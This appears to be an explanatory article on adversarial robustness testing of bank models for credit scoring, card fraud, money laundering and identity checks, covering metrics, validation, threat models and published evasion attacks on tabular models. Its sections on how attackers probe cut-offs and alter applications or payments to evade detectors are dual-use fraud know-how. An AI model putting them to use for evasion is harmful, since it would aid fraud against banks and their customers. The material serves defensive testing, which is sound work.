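# Adversarial Robustness Testing of Financial Models Before Release and Over Time

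## What the models do and how banks approve them

Adversarial robustness testing means attacking a statistical model, before or after its release, to measure how often someone who shapes the inputs can make it err. Banks and payment firms particularly need this testing. Their models help decide who gets a loan, which cards to block, which accounts to investigate and whether new customers are who they claim to be. Some of the people these models assess gain money from a wrong answer, and many of them can try again with a changed application or a different payment if the first attempt fails.

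All of these uses are now ordinary banking practice. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists creditworthiness assessment, fraud detection, money laundering detection, and remote customer identification among banks' uses of AI. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 58% of industry respondents had AI for fraud detection at pilot stage or beyond, and 54% had it for credit risk modelling.

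### Four models and their thresholds

The four kinds of model have the same basic structure. Each takes in a record and outputs a number, and the bank acts according to whether that number is above or below a threshold it has chosen.

A credit-scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. Some inputs, such as stated income, come from the applicant, and others come from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of past borrowing. The example scorecards in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) use monthly income and the number of times a person has paid 30 to 59 days late, and they count a debt more than 90 days past due as a default. The lender then picks a cut-off. In an example from *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), the lender accepts a borrower whose estimated probability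 of serious delinquency is 10% or less.

A lender loses the unpaid balance when its model scores a bad borrower as safe. If the model scores a good borrower as risky, that person loses the loan and the lender loses the interest. Nobody discovers this second error, because a lender observes repayment only from the people it accepted. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants; 169 of those 4,000 defaulted. Lenders also owe declined applicants an explanation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) contrasts the traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each characteristic and so gives reasons directly, with gradient-boosted decision trees. Reasons are harder to extract from these models because they combine many small trees, and the effect of one characteristic can depend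 on several others.

Payment-fraud models work much faster and assess one transaction at a time. *Credit card fraud detection system*, part of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control. The payment terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, stop the most obvious cases within milliseconds. The system then adds history to the payment data (average spending, the number of transactions that day, where the last purchases took place), and a set of scoring rules and a statistical model each assign a fraud score. A high score raises an alert, and an investigator calls the cardholder, blocks a suspect card and records a verdict of "genuine" or "fraudulent" that later serves as training data. In this design the model runs after authorisation, so it mostly prevents a second fraud on the same card.

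When a model misses a fraud, the type of payment affects who bears the loss. Reported payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to a joint report by EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payment. For cards, the split varied widely by country, and users bore more than half of the losses in several countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). A false alarm leaves an honest customer without a working card and takes up an investigator's time.

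Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring looks for accounts that move criminal proceeds, usually by finding suspicious patterns across many transactions. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) gives the example of an account whose hourly transaction rate jumps sixfold and which then pays seven new counterparties within thirty minutes. A score above the threshold opens a case. An investigator closes it or files a suspicious-transaction report with the authorities, and the bank may restrict the account. The same paper treats investigators' capacity as the binding constraint, because a system that raises more alerts than staff can review is unusable however well it detects laundering. Missing a launderer costs the bank little at first, because the loss falls on the victims of the underlying crime. It reaches the bank only if a supervisor later finds the bank's controls inadequate.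 A wrong alert can leave an innocent person unable to use their own money.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is. When someone opens an account by phone, software typically compares the photograph on an identity document with a selfie or short video. It scores how closely the faces match and how likely it is that a live person is in front of the camera. If both scores clear their thresholds, the account opens. Otherwise, the applicant repeats the check or goes to a human reviewer. Fake biometric traits are a common example in research on attacks, and one of the main cases in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017). *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), adds deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or voices of a person. A false match harms the person impersonated and anyone the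 impostor later cheats through the account, while a false rejection shuts out a genuine customer.

### Measuring a model when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is a nearly worthless measure for fraud models because fraud is rare. The best-known public data set, *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015), covers two days of European card payments in September 2013. Of its 284,807 transactions, 492, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. A model that flags nothing is right about the other 284,315, so its accuracy is 99.83%. The 0.17% rate comes from an old two-day sample and is no guide to fraud today.

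Suppose a model flags 1,000 of those transactions and catches 400 of the 492 frauds. Its 600 false alarms and 92 misses add up to 692 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.76%. That is lower than the accuracy of the model that does nothing, though any bank would prefer it. Precision and recall show why. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, here 400 out of 492, or 81%. The do-nothing model has a recall of zero and, as *Deep Learning Methods for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2020) points out, no defined precision, because there are no flagged cases to divide by.

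Both figures depend on the threshold. If the bank lowers it, the model catches at least as many frauds and usually raises more false alarms. To judge how well the model ranks transactions without choosing a threshold, analysts plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the PR-AUC. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* works through an example with ten transactions, two of them fraudulent. The model gives the frauds scores of 0.90 and 0.35, and two genuine payments score between them, at 0.45 and 0.40.

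| Threshold | Flagged | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The usual estimate of the area is average precision, AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ, where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the nth threshold. The formula weights each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold. Recall rises twice in the table, so the sum is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.75. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.2 in the table and 0.0017 in the 2013 card data.

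Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of genuine cases wrongly flagged. This measure makes models look better than they are when the event is rare. In the 2013 data, wrongly flagging 1% of genuine payments means about 2,800 false alarms, against at most 492 frauds. The Fraud Detection Handbook puts the share of transactions that staff can check by hand closer to 0.1%, so almost all of the ROC curve describes thresholds that no bank could use. The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. Of two decision trees in the handbook's simulation, one had the better ROC area and the other had the better average precision.

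### One model from development to retraining

Suppose a bank wants to replace its card-fraud model. The steps below follow the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes common practice at large American banks.

Developers start with a written statement of purpose. They gather past transactions with known outcomes, train the model and test it on records it has not seen. These records can be held back at random (out-of-sample testing) or taken from a later period than the training data (out-of-time testing). Out-of-time testing is closer to real use. For instance, the handbook's simulation trains on one week of payments, skips the next week to allow for late fraud reports, and tests on the third.

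The model then goes through validation. Reviewers with the expertise to understand it, and the independence and standing to object to it, examine its design, data and results. They may compare it with other models, and they document its limitations and suitable uses. Someone with authority then approves the model, approves it with conditions or sends it back. Once the model is approved, the bank puts it into use. The Federal Reserve generally expects validation before first use, but it accepts that an urgent business need may require using the model first. In that case, the bank might restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

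A deployment gate belongs between validation and release. It is a test the model must pass, or a decision someone must document, before the model handles real customers. Most banks already have some kind of gate in the approval step, but it is unclear whether anyone has attacked the model by then. Validators are well suited to do this, since developers who attack their own model tend to try the attacks they have already thought of.

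After release, the bank monitors the model by comparing its scores with outcomes, which often arrive weeks or months later. When performance slips, the two main remedies are recalibration and retraining. Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities but keeps its ranking of cases, while retraining fits the model again on recent data and can change the ranking too. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) draw this distinction in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, and count a retraining as five times as costly as a recalibration to reflect computing, validation and governance.

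The same distinction helps a bank decide when to re-test. A retrained model ranks cases differently, so the results of earlier attacks no longer apply, and the bank has good reason to repeat the attacks before the new version goes live. Recalibration changes less. A disguised fraud that ranked below most genuine payments still ranks there afterwards, but the adjusted probabilities can move cases across a fixed threshold, so the bank should at least recount how many disguised frauds get through. The bank also has reason to re-test an unchanged model when fraudsters find a new method that the old test did not include.

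### Terms for attacks and for change

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps making correct decisions when someone deliberately shapes its inputs to cause an error. A card-fraud model is robust if it still flags a stolen card after the thief has split one large purchase into several small ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker shapes an input so that the model wrongly accepts it or fails to flag it, as when a loan applicant overstates income by just enough to cross the cut-off. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data used to train or retrain the model, for example by running a group of accounts that show no suspicious activity for months so that the next version treats their pattern as normal.

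Models can also fail without an attacker. Data drift is a change in the mix of inputs, as when card payments abroad surge in the holiday season. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and the correct answer, as when a tiny online payment, once harmless, becomes a sign that someone is checking whether a stolen card works. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) defines concept drift as a change from one period to the next in p(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y (here, fraud) given inputs X. If only the inputs shift, p(Y|X) stays the same. Many authors call both kinds of change concept drift. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes natural drift from the adversarial drift that fraudsters cause by adapting.

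Robustness drift is a change over time in how well a model resists attack, whether or not its ordinary accuracy changes. For example, a retrained credit model might rely more on stated income, so that overstating income by the same amount wins approval more often, while accuracy on honest applicants stays the same.

### Why a test on past data misses the attacker

Out-of-time testing handles natural drift reasonably well, but a good result is poor evidence of robustness to attack. Biggio and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption behind all tests on collected data, that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. An adaptive opponent deliberately breaks that assumption. Last quarter's data contains the frauds people tried against last quarter's model, and they will try different ones once they have had some practice with its successor.

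Overall recall is Σ πₖrₖ, where πₖ is the share of frauds that are of type k and rₖ is the model's recall on that type. Suppose 95% of last quarter's frauds were large purchases, of which the new model catches 90%, and 5% were strings of small purchases, of which it catches 20%. The out-of-time test reports a recall of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 86.5%, and the model passes. Fraudsters then notice that small purchases go through, and strings of them grow to half of all fraud. Recall drops to 55%, though the model has not changed. It was just as weak against small purchases at release, but they made up only 5% of the frauds in the test. A type of fraud that nobody had yet tried would have had a weight of zero, and the test would have provided no estimate of rₖ for it.

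Fraud does move like this. The EBA credits strong customer authentication, a European requirement for a second proof of identity when paying, with reducing the fraud it was designed to stop. But it also reports that newer fraud often targets payments exempt from the requirement or manipulates customers into authenticating the payment. Credit data also lack outcomes for declined applicants. The German bank has repayment records for 4,000 accepted applicants but not for the other 5,780, so a test on those records covers only people the old scorecard accepted. If the new model would accept a kind of dishonest application that the old one always declined, the records contain no examples of it.

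Past data carry some information about attackers. If the new model closely resembles the old one, evasions that worked before will probably work again, and an analyst can measure recall on known tricks separately. But this covers only tricks already in the data. Biggio and colleagues propose simulating attacks before release, based on an explicit model of what the adversary wants, knows and can alter. These simulations often produce a figure for robust recall, the share of bad cases the model still catches when a stated set of attacks disguises them. In the invented example, robust recall falls to 20% when a simulated fraudster can freely switch to small purchases.

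## What fraudsters and applicants can know and change

Measured robust recall depends on the attacker the tester assumed. An applicant with one loan form and a gang with two thousand stolen cards will get very different results from the same model. A threat model describes the assumed attacker in writing, so that readers of the test result can judge whether such an attacker is likely.

For a financial model it needs six entries. The goal is the error the attacker wants, such as an approved loan. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model, its data and the victim. Access to answers is what the attacker sees after each attempt, and how soon. Mutable features are the inputs the attacker can change. The budget is the number of attempts the attacker can make, and the cards, accounts or identities available for them. Expected profit determines whether the attack is worth anyone's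 trouble. A rough formula is

n(pG − c) − F

where n is the number of attempts, p the chance that one gets through, G the takings from a success, c the average cost of an attempt (including any card or account lost) and F the price of whatever the attacker learned beforehand. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.3nG, so information that costs more than this is a bad buy for the attacker.

The table gives the entries for a lone opportunist and an organised group. The credit and card rows draw partly on the studies below. The other rows are starting assumptions, which a bank should correct using its own case files.

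| Model and attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access to answers | Mutable features | Budget | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: lone applicant | One loan, often with every intention of repaying | Common advice about scores | Approval or refusal, with reasons | Stated income, expenses and debts | A few applications | The use of the loan, or a lower rate |
| Credit: organised group | Many loans that nobody will repay | Patterns in earlier decisions | Many decisions to compare | Whole applications; bureau records only slowly | Dozens of identities or more | Loan principal, less the cost of identities |
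| Card fraud: lone thief | Spending before the bank blocks the card | Card details, little about the holder's habits | Payment accepted or refused; a block may follow later | Amount, time, merchant | One card or a few | Value of the goods |
| Card fraud: organised group | Steady takings across many cards | Sometimes old bank data or victims' payment histories | Thousands of answers, each at the risk of a card | The same, coordinated across cards | Hundreds of cards or more | Takings, less the cards lost |
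| AML: lone account holder | Moving one sum unnoticed | General awareness of monitoring | Almost none until the bank restricts the account | Amount, timing, payee | One account | A fee or a share |
| AML: organised group | Moving money continuously | Experience of which accounts banks restricted | Slow and partial | Amounts, timing and the pattern of accounts | Many accounts | Sums moved, less fees and frozen balances |
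| KYC: lone impostor | One account in another person's name | The steps of the check | Pass, retry or referral, usually at once | The document and image presented | A few tries | What the account can obtain |
| KYC: organised group | Many accounts | Results pooled across attempts | The same, many times over | Fake faces and documents | Many identities and cheap retries | Use or resale of the accounts |

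Seeing a model's answers lets people probe it, which means submitting inputs to learn from its responses. Some of the best evidence of probing comes from *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), which covers every scoring trial for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered the customer's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected anything worse than a cut-off. The officers earned fees on completed loans, and they could change an entry and score the customer again. They ran 442,255 trials for 242,011 applications. The number of trials jumped for applications just worse than the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11, the jump moved to the new cut-off.

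In one case, an officer raised a customer's monthly income by €50 and cut the recorded liabilities from €23,000 to €10,000, which changed the score from a rejected 12 to an acceptable 11. The officer then tried liabilities of €19,000, which failed, and went back to €10,000. An officer can do this without knowing the formula, as long as they can see the result and try again. A credit threat model should therefore include brokers and employees who see scores, as well as applicants.

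### How much knowledge helps

Research on evasion of banking fraud detectors usually starts from a 2020 experiment on online transfers. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, used two sets of real transactions from one banking group: 548,833 from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15. Both sets contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers worked with bank experts to add synthetic frauds, about 1% of the total. They attacked six detectors, including a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and Banksealer, which the bank already used. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transactions, roughly as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

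The simulated attacker had taken over a victim's online account and used a substitute detector to choose which transfers to attempt. The attacker fully controlled only the amount and timing of each transfer. The detectors also used totals and averages over the victim's past transfers, which the attacker could influence but not set.

The researchers gave the attacker four levels of knowledge and tried three strategies, from many small transfers to a few large ones. The table shows the share of attempted frauds each detector missed, as a range over the three strategies.

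| What the attacker knew | Random forest | Neural network | Gradient-boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector; older data from the same bank | 60–63% | 85–89% | 80–87% | 98–100% |
| The detector's training data | 57–59% | 87–89% | 76–83% | 98–100% |
| How the detector computes its inputs | 52–65% | 85–93% | 73–93% | 100% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

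Carminati and colleagues summarise the range as 60% to 100%, although a few settings were lower, down to 45% against a detector that learned from analysts' feedback. Partial knowledge hardly helped the attacker. An attacker with full knowledge always evaded detection, but this was nearly guaranteed, since that attacker held an exact copy of the detector and sent only the transfers that the copy passed. Against the random forest, this meant abandoning about two thirds of the planned transfers.

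These evasion rates should be compared with how much fraud each detector caught before it was attacked. Logistic regression caught only 46% of ordinary synthetic frauds and Banksealer caught 11.5%, while the random forest caught 96%. Near-total evasion of a detector that already misses about half of all fraud is weak evidence of the attack's strength, and the random forest's fall from 96% to about 40% is much better evidence. Even so, the random forest caught at least one transfer in 68% to 93% of the attacks by the least informed attacker, counting all the transfers from one victim's account as a single attack. Both p and c in the profit formula were high.

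Even in the "black-box" setting, that attacker had a month of each victim's transactions and the old bank data, and few thieves have either.

An attack built on a substitute model works only if it also fools the real target, and published transfer rates vary widely. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, altered frauds to fool a logistic regression, cutting its recall from 92% to 56%. They then tested 36 of the successful frauds on a random forest, and 34 (94%) fooled it too. Carminati and colleagues had earlier used three standard attacks from image recognition, and only 9% to 16% of the altered frauds transferred from a neural network to a random forest. Cartella (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, reports a rate of 13.6% against a real production system.

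The 94% figure in *Foe for Fraud* is poor evidence of what a thief could do. Both models were trained on the same 2013 card data, so they probably shared weak spots, and the attack changed inputs that no thief can set. In the paper's example, the attack lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and moved the time by 2.2 seconds, which a thief could manage, but it also moved each of the 28 anonymised components by 2.2. These components are mixtures of confidential fields, and nobody outside the data's owner can tell whether any real payment would produce the new values. The result is still a decent warning to banks that train two models on the same records and count the second as an independent defence.

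### Composing a payment from nothing

Researchers in Brussels argue that most published attacks assume the wrong kind of attacker. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) starts with the practical obstacles. Stolen cards cost money, and an accepted payment does not prove success because an investigator may block the card afterwards. The thief also cannot see some inputs, such as the recent number of frauds at a shop's terminal.

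In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) raise the more fundamental objection that card fraud differs from attacks on image classifiers. Those attacks start from a particular picture and change it as little as possible so that a person will not notice. A thief with a stolen card has no original payment to preserve and can choose the amount, time and merchant freely. The payment need not look normal to a person either, because investigators see only the few payments with the highest scores. In image research, attackers can usually query the model many times before the real attack, but for a card thief every query is a real attempt.

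When Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested existing attacks under conditions specific to card fraud, a naive attack that sampled payments at random outperformed all of them. They conclude that penetration testing with existing attacks is "not a viable approach". A bank that relies on such tests could have a model that resists every attack in a standard software library but still lets through someone who tries different payments.

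In the *FRAUD-RLA* experiments, an attacker's success depended heavily on which inputs the attacker controlled. *FRAUD-RLA* used simulated card data to compare an attacker who imitated the statistics of genuine payments with one who learned from each acceptance or refusal. The two models tested, a random forest and a neural network, caught 82% and 81% of ordinary fraud. The imitator got past them 86% and 90% of the time when it controlled every input, but 26% and 33% of the time when it had no access to the card and terminal histories. Under the same restriction, the learning attacker's success rate over 4,000 attempts averaged 28% against the random forest and 97% against the neural network, a difference that the models' similar recall on ordinary fraud did not predict.

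The number of attempts also mattered. When the learning attacker controlled every input, its average success rate against the random forest was 15% over the first 300 attempts, 37% over 1,000 and 75% over 4,000. At 15%, 255 of the first 300 attempts fail, and the fraudster may lose a card each time. The simulation also favoured the attacker by giving it a true answer immediately after every attempt. Lunghi and colleagues asked in 2023 how many cards make a realistic threat, and the question still lacks a good answer. Lunghi (2025) has since modelled fraudsters on real industrial data and found that they know little about the cards they steal.

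The easiest improvement to a test suite is a random baseline. The tester composes payments from valid values of the inputs a thief controls, attaches them to real card histories, and counts how many get through. A sophisticated attack that cannot beat this baseline adds little. The suite should report success at several budgets, along with the number of cards lost, and any substitute model should be trained on different data from the target model. The suite should also include tests that assume full knowledge of the model. A bank that owns the model can run these easily, and they cover dishonest insiders and give an upper limit on what less informed attackers could do with the same inputs.

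### Gaming and real improvement

A card thief never becomes the rightful cardholder, but a loan applicant who changes their record may become a better borrower. Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to a scoring rule they know, and how to choose the rule with that response in mind. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it up as a game. The lender publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with features x then moves to the features y that maximise

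f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so a rejected applicant moves only if some accepted position costs less than 2 to reach.

Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose true score is above 600, and applicants will pay for up to 49 extra points if that gets them accepted. If the lender sets the cut-off at 601, everyone with a true score of 552 or more gets in. If it sets the cut-off at 650, applicants from 601 to 649 buy their way up, those at 600 or below find it too expensive, and the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted. But qualified applicants below 650 have to pay for points that carry no information about them, and any who refuse are rejected. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the expected cost to qualified people as the rule's social burden.

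Keeping the rule secret is a weak alternative. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks and that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, as the loan officers did with the cut-off.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the cost c in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that imitated lenders who score borrowers on their phone use. They paid participants to change particular habits and recorded how far each habit moved. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to manipulate than measures of variability. The app also rewarded people whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. When participants could see the rule for these rewards, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, compared with about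 8% for a model that took the measured costs into account. Participants weren't repaying loans, so the percentages may not transfer to credit. Still, the experiment suggests that a threat model should include how much each feature costs to change, not just whether it can be changed.

In the basic game, the applicant's true quality is fixed, so every response is gaming. Credit applicants can also improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares gaming by renting a tradeline, which means paying to appear on a stranger's well-run credit account, with improving by repaying on time or taking a small loan designed to build a credit record. Based on published estimates, it assumes that gaming adds 7 to 45 points to a credit score and costs about $300, while improvement adds 45 to 85 points and costs about $390. In its simulations, a lender that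 expects gaming usually sets a higher cut-off. Most unqualified applicants can then no longer reach it by renting a tradeline, and more of them choose to improve.

It can be hard to tell whether an applicant has gamed a model or really improved. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) cites changing how one spends on different credit cards as an example of gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) also mentions applicants who adjust their credit utilisation, the share of their credit limit in use, but its model treats a move towards features associated with better outcomes in the original data as real improvement. That assumption is in doubt for a credit test. Past borrowers with low utilisation may have repaid because they had money to spare, and an applicant who moves a balance elsewhere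 has no more money than before.

An evasion rate can be misleading if it counts real improvements in applicants' finances along with false information. Suppose a tester takes 200 declined applicants who would have defaulted, overstates the income of 100 and clears the overdue debts of the other 100. The model then approves 30 of those with false incomes and 60 of those with cleared debts. Counting all 90 gives an evasion rate of 45%, but the 60 approvals are mistakes only if those people would still default after paying what they owed. For a developer under pressure to lower the rate, the easiest way could be to make the model ignore overdue debts. The model would then predict default less accurately, and catching up on payments would no longer improve an applicant's chance of approval.

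Repayment data can eventually settle such cases. Some of the loan officers' repeat trials were presumably honest corrections, but Berg and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in trials was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate, after controlling for loan, customer and officer. A new model has no repayment data before release, but a tester can still count approvals after a false statement as evasion, since overstating income doesn't help an applicant repay. The tester can report approvals after changes that might improve repayment separately.

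## Testing credit and card-fraud models with realistic altered records

A threat model lists the inputs an attacker can change but not which changes would fool a particular model, and there are too many combinations to try by hand. Testers therefore take cases that the model gets right, such as loans it rejects that did default, and run a program that alters each record until the model accepts it. The hard part is keeping the records realistic. A photograph still looks real after a few pixels change, but changing a few numbers in a loan application can produce one that no lender could receive. An altered record is a feasible attack only if it fools the model and is still a valid record that the attacker could submit.

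### Altering one loan application

Take an application for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The monthly instalment follows from the amount A, the monthly rate r and the number of months n:

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here (1.01)³⁶ is about 1.43077, so the instalment is 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.43077 / 0.43077, or $332.14. Suppose a test cuts the amount to $9,164 and leaves the instalment at $332.14. A model that uses both inputs will still produce a score, perhaps one low enough for approval. But the record is invalid, because no 36-month loan of $9,164 at 1% has that instalment. The lender's own software calculates the instalment, so no applicant could submit this combination. The test can repair the record by applying the formula to the new amount, which gives an instalment of $304.38.

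A full test runs in rounds. Each round proposes a change, undoes any changes to features the attacker cannot control, reduces the rest to fit a budget, repairs the record and queries the model. If the model still rejects the application, the next round starts from the altered record. The table follows an invented application through one round.

| Step | Loan amount | Stated income | Open credit accounts | Instalment |
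|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | $10,000 | $50,000 | 8 | $332.14 |
| Propose a change | $8,500 | $59,000 | 7 | $320.00 |
| Undo changes to fixed features | $8,500 | $59,000 | 8 | $320.00 |
| Cut back to the budget | $9,164 | $56,164 | 8 | $320.00 |
| Repair | $9,164 | $56,164 | 8 | $304.38 |

The number of open accounts comes from a credit bureau, so the test restores it to its original value. The budget lets each feature move by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The standard deviations come from *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), which reports $8,357 for loan amounts and $61,638 for annual incomes across 396,030 loans from the American platform Lending Club.

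In symbols, one round is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = R( P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + m ⊙ Δ⁽ᵏ⁾ ) )

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the record after k rounds and Δ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the proposed change. The mask m has a 1 for each mutable feature and a 0 for each fixed one, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. P is the projection onto the budget. If no feature may move more than ε from its original value xᵢ, then

P(z)ᵢ = min( max( zᵢ, xᵢ − ε ), xᵢ + ε )

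Other tests limit the total distance ‖z − x‖ to ε instead. When z is farther than ε from x, they replace it with x + ε(z − x)/‖z − x‖.

The repair, R, recalculates formulas, rounds counts to whole numbers and restores categories. Models usually store a category such as card type in several columns, with a 1 in the column for the right type and 0 in the others. An attack can change these values to 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard, and the repair then sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0.

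Because the repair comes last, it can push a record slightly over budget. In the example, the instalment is $27.76 below its original value, which exceeds the limit of a tenth of its standard deviation, $25.07. A careful test therefore measures the distance again after the repair. Repair also can't guarantee that a record is obtainable, because the formula holds the interest rate fixed and a real lender might quote a different rate for the smaller loan.

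### Three ways to find a change

Neural networks and logistic regression are differentiable, which means that calculus gives the effect of a tiny change in each input. This list of effects is the gradient, and a gradient attack uses it to choose the next change. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, developed one called CAPGD for data with rules. Its basic proposal is Δ = η∇L, where η is the step size, ∇ denotes the gradient and

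L(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penaltyⱼ(x)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model's output h(x) is, given the true outcome y. Each penalty is zero when the record obeys rule j and grows with the size of the violation. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to write such penalties. For example, the rule that a person cannot have more open accounts than total accounts becomes max(0, open − total), so a record with 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of 2. CAPGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and carries over part of the previous move. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, because a single start can get stuck among invalid records.

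Search attacks don't need a gradient. MOEVA, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of altered records and scores each on how close it comes to fooling the model, how far it is from the original record, and how badly it breaks the rules. It then combines the best records into new ones and repeats the process. The search is thorough but slow. In the 2024 experiments on Lending Club data, MOEVA took 49 to 124 seconds per run, compared with 1 to 5 seconds for CAPGD.

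Query-only attacks use only the model's outputs. ZOO and Square Attack use the score. ZOO estimates a gradient from small differences in the score, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the decision. They start from a record the model accepts and move it towards the original as long as the model still accepts it. MOEVA can also run on the model's outputs alone.

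The choice of attack matters because banks commonly use tree models, such as XGBoost. A tree gives the same score to every record that falls between the same cut-points, so a tiny change in income usually has no effect, and the gradient is zero or undefined. Running CAPGD on XGBoost therefore does nothing, and an inexperienced tester could mistake the unchanged score for perfect robustness. Search and query-only attacks do work on trees. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which used cybersecurity data, XGBoost was highly susceptible to Square Attack on a phishing data set. Adding attacked records to its training data raised its score on a robustness index from 0.372 to 0.755. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) introduces a decision-only attack designed for tables that mix numbers and categories.

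### From image software to constrained attacks

The first tests used attack software written for images. Cartella trained XGBoost on 1,000 German loan applications, then tried to get the model to accept altered versions of the 82 risky test applications it had correctly rejected. The standard versions of the Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO attacks never succeeded. They were set up for models that reject scores above 0.5, but this one rejected scores above 0.192, so the attacks stopped too early and reported successes that were still rejections. With the threshold set to 0.192, all three succeeded every time.

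In those records, 87% of the values HopSkipJump produced were impossible for their field, as were 48% of Boundary's. Cartella then corrected the values in each field and held four features fixed, including age and credit history, and the success rate stayed at 100%. In one case, changing only the code for the applicant's checking account cut the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. The unchanged success rate is good evidence that the attacks did not depend on unrealistic values, but it comes from one small model. The corrections also treated each field separately, so an instalment could be inconsistent with its loan.

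Early gradient attacks that handled relations between fields were weak. In the 2024 experiments, five neural networks caught between 66% and 70% of the bad Lending Club loans before any attack. CAPGD's predecessor, CPGD, left all five figures unchanged, while CAPGD cut them to between 0.2% and 55.5%. Simonetto and colleagues then combined CAPGD with MOEVA, a slower search, in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which uses MOEVA only on the loans where CAPGD fails. CAA brought four of the networks below 8%, but the fifth still caught 53.6%. These figures are robust recall, since the attacks altered only bad loans and any invalid record counted as a failed attack.

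When the researchers removed the repair step from each round of CAPGD, the attack became much weaker on the loan data. A network called TabNet caught 30.4% of the attacked loans, compared with 6.3% when the step was included. Removing it made almost no difference on their three data sets from outside finance. Repair probably mattered more for the loans because some of their rules, such as the instalment formula, fix one field exactly, and a small random change almost always breaks such a rule.

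*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks on five data sets, including Lending Club. Among networks with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to resistance to attacks that obeyed them, so a bank that chose its model using the unconstrained test could easily pick the wrong one. The benchmark didn't attack tree models, although XGBoost ranked unaltered loans at least as well as every network.

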